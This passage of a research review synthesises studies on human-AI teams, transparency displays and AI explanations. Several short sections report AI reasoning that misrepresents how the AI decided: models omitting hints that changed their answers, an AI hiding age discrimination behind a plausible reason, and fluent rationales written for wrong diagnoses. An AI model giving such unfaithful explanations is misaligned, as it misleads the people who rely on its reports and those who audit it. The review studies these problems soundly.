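Clinical meta-analyses are much smaller. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten peer-reviewed studies, from a search up to June 2025, that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be used for the pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, which was that clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right. The interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is practically uninformative.

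Another pair of studies scored diagnosis and treatment together and showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points. Their results varied so much that a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. The models saved no time overall. Clinical notes improved in quality, but 26% to 36% contained factual errors or had comparable error rates, which Wang and colleagues say undermined the gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

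There is more evidence on how well AI reads scans, but still little on how well people read them with AI. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled results separately for AI alone, unaided readers and readers with AI. AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%. All three correctly cleared 92% or 93% of patients without a fracture. This looks like augmentation without synergy, but only three studies tested readers with AI. The groups also came from different sets of studies, so differences between patients or readers could explain gaps this small.

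More studies won't solve the problem unless researchers measure the same things. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, mostly about interpreting diagnostic tests. These studies defined effectiveness inconsistently across tasks.

### Dividing the work

Giving people and AI different parts of a task looked promising in both Vaccaro reviews. The 2024 estimate of synergy was 0.22, but it came from four effect sizes in three experiments, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The experiments themselves say more than their average does:

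- In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, physiotherapists corrected the features an AI was using to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- Hemmer and colleagues built an AI that predicted how well a person would classify each image. It kept the images on which it expected to do better and passed on the rest. The team scored 84%, the people 67% and the AI 75%.
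- Lai and colleagues had an AI summarise posts and people edit the summaries. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by themselves.

In the summary experiment, the weaker writer produced the draft. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that synergy requires giving each part of the work to the human or the AI, whichever does it better, and the first two systems came closer to doing that.

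In the 2026 review, division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The synergy result is fairly weak because the researchers tested many features. It also has the same problem as the finding on explanations, since researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that split easily, where a team would do well anyway.

### When every team works the same way

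Pooling can reveal the effect of a design choice only if experimenters have tried different options. Because a person had the last word in nearly all the systems in the 2024 review, override rights hardly varied. The review therefore can't show whether teams would do better if people had less power to overrule the AI, or used it differently. Neither Vaccaro review reports timing as a moderator. (Other reviews cover transparency and the degree of automation.)

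*Beyond AI advice* compared AI advice with a second person's tiebreak, using more than 41,000 decisions. The tiebreak was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5. It required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The tiebreak arrangement usually beat advice even when the advice came with an explanation. It was more accurate in 11 of 16 such comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker did little better than chance.

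The researchers assembled these tiebreak teams afterwards from answers that people had given without AI, so nobody worked in one. A real tiebreaker who knew that a colleague and the AI disagreed might decide differently. The arrangement also changes two things at once, since the first person answers without seeing the AI's advice and no longer has the final say. The gain could come from either change, and separating their effects requires experiments that vary one at a time.

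## Simulator experiments on transparency

In a simulator, researchers can change what the display shows while keeping the task and the AI's advice the same. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have done this repeatedly with a task in which students choose a vehicle for a mission. Students who saw more of the system's reasoning usually accepted more of its correct advice but rarely caught more of its errors. Nuclear power plant operators have also benefited from transparency, though not when the automation ran the whole plant.

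### Goals, reasoning and outcomes

Many of these displays follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has three levels of information about an automated system:

- Level 1 is what the system is trying to do and its current state.
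- Level 2 is the reasoning behind its action or advice.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, for example if the person follows its advice.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes a display for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Level 1 showed the robot's remaining resources, Level 2 showed its priorities in following the squad, and Level 3 showed how its plans would later affect its resources.

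Experimenters usually make the levels cumulative, so a "high transparency" display contains all three. If people do better with it than with Level 1 alone, the experiment can't show whether the reasoning or the projected outcome helped. Level 2 also adds some explanation depth.

### One mission, step by step

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to search an area. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, with lower scores being better. The importance of each score varied from mission to mission. Symbols on the map, such as rain, changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its route, and students were supposed to ignore the rest.

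In the first of two experiments, a mission went like this:

1. For six seconds, the student sees the map, the symbols and the weights, but no vehicle scores and no advice.
2. The student rates the difficulty of the mission from 1 to 10.
3. On two thirds of the missions, the student confirms a level of transparency that the researchers have assigned. On the rest, the student chooses it.
4. The scores appear, and a program called the Recommender labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The student has up to 24 seconds to choose.
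5. The screen shows whether the Recommender and the student were right.

The Recommender is right on 80% of missions. When it is wrong, it has overlooked a symbol or miscalculated its effect.

Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision in a mission. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 20 and vehicle 2 has 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 7, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1. With low transparency, the student sees this advice and a table of the weight the Recommender gave each score. To find the error, the student has to work out the scores from the map.

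With high transparency, the student also sees bar charts of the scores the Recommender calculated. Each bar has a symbol above it for every factor the Recommender took into account. Vehicle 1's bar shows 20 and has no rain symbol, so anyone who compares the chart with the map can spot the mistake. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of easy check. However, students couldn't simply reject every plan that contained an error, because the Recommender also made small errors in 10% of the missions where its advice was right.

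### Better judgement or more agreement

A student who accepts more right advice may have become better at recognising it, or may just be agreeing more often. To separate the two, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. *H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

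- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). A higher value means that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.
- Bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A lower value means that the person is more inclined to agree.

The radiologist with the 100 X-rays accepted 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of about 0.6. If she became more willing to agree but no better at judging advice, she might accept 95% of the right advice and 85% of the wrong. Her *d′* would still be about 0.6, but she would get 79 X-rays right instead of 77.

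Something like this may have happened in the first experiment, which had 73 students. High transparency raised the correct acceptance rate from 88% to 92% and moved *c* from −0.30 to −0.48, but it did not measurably change *d′*. The correct rejection rate was lowest with high transparency, although that difference could be due to chance.

Tatasciore and colleagues thought that mixing low and high transparency at random might have stopped students from developing a routine for reading the charts, and that the six-second preview might have made the charts less useful. In a second experiment, with 88 other students, they removed the preview and gave each level of transparency its own block of 50 missions. High transparency again raised the correct acceptance rate and also sped up correct decisions.

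The overall test for *d′* was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but in the last block, students with high transparency were clearly better at telling right advice from wrong than students with low transparency. The first block showed no such difference, so people may need practice before the charts help them.

The researchers then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from their laboratory. On average, high transparency improved *d′*, sped up correct decisions, reduced perceived workload, increased trust and made people more inclined to agree. *d′* improved because people accepted correct advice more often; their correct rejection rate didn't improve.

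High transparency improved *d′* in all four earlier experiments, so the analysis can't have included a similar vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), some of whom belong to the same research group. In that experiment, more transparency lowered both *d′* and the correct rejection rate. Including it might reduce the pooled gain.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports one of the clearest positive results. In the experiment, 131 students used a Recommender that was right on 75% of missions. High transparency raised the correct acceptance rate from about 86% to 91%, while the correct rejection rate barely changed, from 72% to 73%. If the students had only become more willing to agree, the same rise in acceptance would have cut their correct rejection rate to about 63%, so they must have become better at recognising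 correct advice.

These rates mean that the team's accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%, above the Recommender's 75%. With high transparency, students corrected the Recommender on about 18% of missions and replaced a right answer on about 7%, so their overrides fixed more errors than they caused. Students were right on about 83% of the unaided practice missions, so this may be synergy. But they practised on only 20 missions, at the start of the session, and probably improved afterwards.

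Charts that reveal the Recommender's mistakes don't help people catch more of them. The researchers suspect that people don't examine the charts closely enough, and an earlier experiment from their laboratory supports this. In it, the researchers told students in advance how reliable the advice would be. High transparency helped students reject wrong advice from a less reliable system but not from a highly reliable one, possibly because people look for errors only when they expect to find them.

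### Letting people choose

Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people who asked for the charts would read them more carefully. Across their two experiments, students who could choose whether to see the charts asked for them on only 41% of missions, although the charts appeared immediately and without penalty. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose high transparency and 16 always did.

In the first experiment, students tended to ask for the charts on missions they had rated as harder. But they didn't ask significantly more often on missions marked "high risk", where a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus.

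Letting students choose the transparency level did not improve *d′* over either fixed level. In the first experiment, students also found the block with the choice more demanding, even though it was half as long. The missions where students asked for the charts were probably harder, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the charts helped on them. For this reason, they hesitate to say that students chose high transparency too rarely.

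### Information without a recommendation

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people study the charts more closely when there is no recommendation to agree with. Of the 142 students in the experiment, one group saw no charts, another saw only the system's final scores, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

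Recommendations raised students' accuracy from 85% of missions to 89%, while the system's recommendations were right on 82.5%. By these averages, students and recommendations together did better than either alone, although two thirds of the students had charts even when they had no recommendation.

Students with charts were more accurate than students without them when there was a recommendation, but the charts made no clear difference when there wasn't one. The researchers had predicted the opposite. However, the difference in the charts' effect between the two cases wasn't significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't show that charts need a recommendation to be useful. It also gives designers little reason to remove the recommendation.

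Students correctly judged whether the charts were accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference is unlikely to matter much in practice.

The kind of information affected speed more than accuracy. Correct decisions took 14.2 seconds without charts, 19.9 seconds with only final scores and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. The group that saw the full calculation also reported less workload than the group that saw only final scores. The researchers attribute this to the simple symbols. Another possible reason is that students can spot a missing symbol at a glance but have to repeat the sum to check a final score.

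Some people may gain much more from transparency than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports a vehicle-selection experiment that measured participants' attention control, their ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. Transparency improved decisions for participants with higher attention control but not for those with lower. Because the researchers couldn't assign attention control, a correlated factor such as motivation might explain the difference. If the finding holds, though, adding information to a display won't help every operator, and employers may also have to consider training and selection.

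### Confidence and known weaknesses

A system can also show how likely its advice is to be right. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, about half the students saw on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance that the advice was right, and the figures were accurate.

| What the student saw | Advice actually right | Correct acceptance rate | Correct rejection rate |
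|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | 90% | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 60% | 87% | 74% |
| No confidence label | 75% | 88% | 73% |

Students used the labels, since they agreed more with advice labeled as more confident. But on average they made no better decisions than students without labels, even with high transparency. The label "somewhat confident" hardly helped them catch errors, perhaps because advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following when one has no other information. The label "highly confident" seems to have made them less careful.

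The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence followed less of its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. That strategy also made them reject the quarter that was right.

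*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from confidence figures in an online experiment that didn't use a simulator. The 272 participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of these four also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and another saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, for example 82.5%. This accuracy figure came from a second, simpler model trained to sort people into groups by how often the AI was wrong about them.

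| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI. Both also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, but the researchers didn't test that difference. They recruited the people without AI separately, so those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

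The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a suitably low confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, people who saw it had 39% lower odds of following a wrong prediction than people who saw only the prediction. When it was misleadingly high, their odds were nearly three times those of the prediction-only group. Figures for similar people had much the same effect. Behzad and colleagues suggest that these figures helped people judge the AI slightly better than confidence did, but the difference wasn't significant.

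These effects roughly cancelled out for wrong predictions, so most of the gain came from people accepting more correct predictions. Confidence may have helped more here than in the vehicle task because people couldn't check a stranger's income, whereas students could work out the best vehicle from the map. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation by changing only whether people can check the answer.

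### Licensed operators

Students have a few hours' practice at a simplified task, while professionals know their systems well and usually have several things to watch. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the crews still ran the plant, using displays that made individual automatic devices more transparent, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The displays showed each device's activity next to the component it controlled.

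Van de Merwe and colleagues report that this helped crews respond faster to faults, notice more deviations from normal operation and complete more of their tasks. Crews also found the work less complex. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the system showed why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, one automated system started up the whole plant from cold, and the crew supervised it and stepped in when necessary. In the high-transparency condition, separate displays listed the system's past and current actions, its next steps and any alerts. Crews with these displays had no better situation awareness and completed no more of their goals than crews who had to work out what the system was doing from the plant's instruments. The crews with the displays also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and carried out fewer checks.

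Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so it can't show which change mattered. If the position caused the problem, putting the same information on the main plant displays might solve it.

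The nuclear results suggest that findings about a single recommendation may not apply to people who supervise a largely independent system. They don't suggest that transparency helps only novices. In another experiment, airline pilots had a task closer to the students', checking where an automatic planner proposed to divert aircraft. With more transparency, they checked its proposals less. This saves time when the proposals are right, but it is worrying if transparency is meant to help people find errors.

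### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields and found that transparency tended to improve performance, usually without adding workload. The benefits were clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could intervene. When people only watched, the results were unclear. They counted the experiments that found an effect rather than calculating an average effect, because many papers reported too little statistical detail. In 12 of the 17, the participants weren't experts in the task.

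Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite reviews, including a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, that link transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or more workload. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

Her result doesn't show that transparency has no effect, because ten studies may be too few to detect a modest average gain, especially if some displays help and others do harm. Researchers use "transparency" for displays as different as a bar chart that exposes a missing factor and a separate screen that lists everything a plant's automation has done. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency meant more text to read, and workload went up.

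The pooled result from Western Australia is easier to interpret because the experiments used nearly the same displays and task, but that also makes it weaker evidence about other workplaces. It comes from one laboratory, and the participants were mainly students who received one recommendation at a time. In the 2024 and 2025 experiments, they also received feedback after every mission, which people in many jobs do not.

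## Experiments on how much an AI should explain

The charts in the vehicle experiments from Western Australia showed how the system worked and also explained a particular recommendation. Other researchers have varied only the explanation. In most of their experiments, fuller explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Average accuracy still often rose because the AI was usually right. The exceptions mostly involved explanations that made the answer easy to check.

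### From an answer to a full rationale

Suppose someone photographs a mole and asks an AI whether it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI could reply at four depths:

- Answer only: "Melanoma."
- Highlighted features: the answer, plus a coloured patch over the part of the photo that influenced it most.
- Short reason: "Melanoma, because the border is irregular."
- Full written rationale: a paragraph on the mole's shape, border, colours and size, which explains which of these suggest melanoma, which suggest a harmless mole, and why melanoma is more likely.

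The patch shows the person where to look but not what to look for. The short reason contains one claim to compare with the photo, and the full rationale contains several, with an explanation of how they fit together.

An experimenter who replaces one word with a paragraph can change the explanation's depth, length and number of mistakes all at once. The AI could add a page of general facts about melanoma, which would make the explanation longer but not deeper, because it would say nothing more about this mole. A deep explanation can also contain mistakes, even when the diagnosis is right. For example, the rationale might describe a melanoma's smooth border as irregular.

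### Experiments that vary the depth

An early experiment by Linder and colleagues (2021) used an AI that judged whether news statements were true, and varied how much detail it gave about its reasons. People who saw more detail understood the AI better, but needed more time and attention to follow the explanations. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that people in a later fact-checking study led by Vera Schmitt found written explanations easier to understand than highlighted features. But they didn't consistently judge claims more accurately, and some became overconfident.

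Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on the mole task. Their 623 participants had no medical training, and each judged 12 photos with help from an AI that was right on 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important areas, others saw similar photos with the same diagnosis, and others read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

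| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing only the answer and confidence, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right on five of every six photos, although the differences in overall accuracy between the four groups could be due to chance. On average, participants were 75.8% accurate with the AI's help, compared with 69.7% without it and 83.3% for the AI alone.

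The written explanations treated ambiguous features as clear signs more often than they invented features, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. That sounds convincing to someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident, so more cautious wording might have misled fewer people.

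### Doctors and written explanations

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photo. Wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. The written explanation raised their accuracy by 17.7 points and the answer alone by 25.8, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers conclude that physicians use an explanation to test their own view, while lay people use it to form one.

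The physicians may simply have been reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first, whether it was right or wrong. With AI, their first choice was right in only about 33% of cases, even though the AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice could also hardly lower their accuracy, because without AI their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. However, medical students relied on the AI more in the same task, which suggests that experience matters.

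Physicians could be persuaded too. When they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share who were right rose only where the AI was right. It rose most, by 19 points, among those who read written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, describes the effect of fluent explanations as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than without AI.

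In the radiology experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, longer explanations weren't always deeper. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a short answer with little or no reasoning, about 63 words long;
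- a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, about 209 words;
- step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis, about 189 words.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who read the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who read the list. The list was the longest of the three, so length alone can't explain the result.

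The AI's accuracy might explain part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. Language models often give better answers when they reason this way, and here GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the short answer. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in 65%. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they adjusted for decision time and text length instead, the gap between step-by-step reasoning and the short answer shrank to 2.5 points. When they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant benefit.

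Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. It probably did compared with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI's first choice 80% of the time with the list and 30% with the reasoning. But radiologists with the short answer followed only 31% of such diagnoses, so the reasoning didn't make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice than the short answer did. Much of its advantage over the short answer may therefore have come from the AI being right more often.

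### The same reasons in different forms

The form of an explanation may make it more persuasive, even if it contains no new information. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. They made a prediction, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final prediction. One group saw no explanation. The other three saw how much each fact about the student counted toward the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the table of facts, as a bar chart or as text.

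When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. Highlights made no clear difference. These estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for the text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22.

Text was especially poor at helping people with no experience of AI tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. People with AI experience switched in 51% and 37% of these cases, respectively, so they were more selective but also missed more good advice.

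However, more than the format changed, because Spillner and colleagues collected the chart and text results in a second round, using a different AI with the same accuracy. They also describe the analysis as exploratory because they ran it after noticing that participants spent very little time on the explanations.

### An explanation or none

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had already found this pattern with older AI. Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Teams did no better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

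In the working paper *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a language model. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases, with five possible diagnoses per case. They divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o with or without its reasons, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time. The table shows the average probability students assigned to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

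| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives smaller differences than the table, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Those figures would produce an average gain of about 2 points, but the paper reports just over 3, which matches the table. In both sets of figures, explanations helped when the AI was right and harmed when it was wrong.

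The harm was greatest for students who had been right at first. Before they saw wrong advice, they gave the correct diagnosis an average of 80%. Afterwards they gave it 36% if the advice came without an explanation and 21% if it came with one. Most of the drop came from the wrong advice itself, and the explanation added to it. For students who had been wrong at first, explaining correct advice raised the final figure from 75% to 88%.

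Khanna and colleagues also calculated how far students should have changed their minds. Let *p* be the probability that a student first gave a diagnosis, and *m* the AI's accuracy. Suppose that the AI recommends this diagnosis, and that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives:

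New probability = *p·m* / [*p·m* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)/4]

A student who had no idea and gave every diagnosis a 20% chance should raise the recommended one to 73%, the AI's accuracy. A student who already gave the recommended diagnosis a 50% chance should raise it to about 92%.

The researchers then used the formula in reverse to calculate how accurate the AI would have had to be to justify the students' actual changes. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as if it were 88% accurate, and students without them as if it were 84% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 79% with explanations and 76% without. Students therefore trusted even unexplained advice too much, and explanations raised the implied accuracy by another three or four percentage points.

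Explaining wrong advice still led to a loss of 6.6 points when the AI gave a set of probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. The loss was 3.1 points when the AI named a single diagnosis, although this smaller loss could be due to chance.

In another experiment, adding a written rationale to an AI's advice seems to have cancelled the benefit of the advice. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Okoone of research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, reports that 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the model's reasons. A panel of four experts provided the correct answers.

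Evaluators who saw only the recommendation agreed with the panel more often than those without AI, but evaluators who also read the reasons didn't. Those who read the reasons were more willing to follow a recommendation to reject, so they let fewer weak entries through but turned away more that the panel wanted to keep. Both groups followed the AI about 75% of the time, so that rate didn't show that one group was doing better.

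Okoone gives no figures for how much accuracy changed. The entries were at an early stage, so the four experts could also have been wrong about which projects deserved to continue. Still, the study is a useful contrast with the one on medical students, whose average results improved with explanations. If explanations make people even modestly more likely to accept mistaken rejections, good projects can be lost.

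### When checking takes less effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to understand and how much money people could earn. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze themselves.

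Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they expect to gain. An explanation saves little effort on an easy maze, because people could quickly solve it without help, and a complicated explanation saves little on a hard maze. Their work fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation has to let people verify the answer, and it adds evidence that effort and rewards affect whether people check.

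The effort of checking them may also explain why the written explanations in the medical experiments did so little to expose errors. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall, but someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border still has to know what counts as irregular. A medical student can confirm that a patient has the symptoms in the explanation, but judging whether those symptoms justify the diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making it.

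People may not read an explanation unless they have a reason to. In the dropout experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases. Spillner and colleagues had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

This test exaggerates the problem, because it came with the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. That is sensible in one way, since an explanation that confirms a decision seems to add little. But if the person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody is likely to look for it.

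Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so the gap doesn't show that reading the explanation made people worse, but time spent is a poor measure of how useful an explanation is.

### Wrong reasons for right advice

An AI can give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Don't be Fooled* by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o always named the correct style, but for one group the researchers had it describe features of the wrong style, such as Art Deco features for an Art Nouveau building. Everyone then classified more buildings without help.

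| Group | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the AI was always right, every mistake in the three AI groups came from rejecting correct advice. People rejected it in 14% of cases with an incorrect explanation and in 7.5% of cases with a correct one. Rejecting an answer because its reasons don't make sense is usually reasonable, so some of these people may have been reading carefully. The experiment can't show whether they would also have rejected wrong answers with poor explanations.

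Incorrect explanations may also have affected what people learned. After the experiment, people who had read them described the three styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers. They also classified fewer buildings correctly without help than people who had read correct explanations, although that difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.085). Their scores on this later test did not differ clearly from those of people who had seen only the answers. Incorrect explanations could still be a concern when hospitals use AI to train junior doctors, because a trainee could learn the right diagnosis for the wrong reason and then apply that reason to another patient.

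Experts may pay less attention to such mistakes. In the radiology experiment, radiologists accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors and 91% when it didn't. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis and ignored the reasoning. But with the short answer and the list, they accepted fewer correct diagnoses when the explanation was wrong. The cases with errors weren't the same as those without, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the error.

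### Reasons that don't reflect how the AI decided

An explanation can be accurate about a case without showing how the AI reached its answer. In the mole experiment, one model classified the photo, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result without access to the first model's reasoning. When the first model wrongly chose melanoma, GPT-4V gave reasons for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanations were the most persuasive in the experiment.

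A language model's step-by-step reasoning can also be fluent without being a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

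As Fok and Weld argue, this matters little when someone only has to check a single answer. But suppose a company asks an AI to screen job applicants and wants to know whether it discriminates. The AI might reject someone because of their age and give a gap in their employment as the reason. A manager who checks the applicant's record will find the gap, so the explanation will seem sound. To detect the discrimination, the company would have to test the AI itself, for example by changing only the applicant's age and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

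### When more depth pays

For average accuracy, the answer depends largely on how often the AI is right. Suppose a fuller explanation raises accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the explanation helps on average when:

*a·g* > (1 − *a*)·*l*, or *a* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

For the medical students, the table gives 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9), so explanations helped if the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. For lay people judging moles, written explanations worked better than the answer and confidence alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Both AIs were right much more often than this. The calculation assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same as the AI improves, and the mole figures are uncertain. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they weren't for the evaluators who rejected promising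 projects.

Khanna and colleagues propose that an AI should explain itself only when its confidence is above a set level, and they estimate that this would produce 25% to 40% more value than explaining everything. They didn't test such a system on people. It would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, because a confident mistake would come with a persuasive explanation. The income experiment by Behzad and colleagues showed how easily an AI can lead people to accept a wrong answer when its confidence is misleadingly high.

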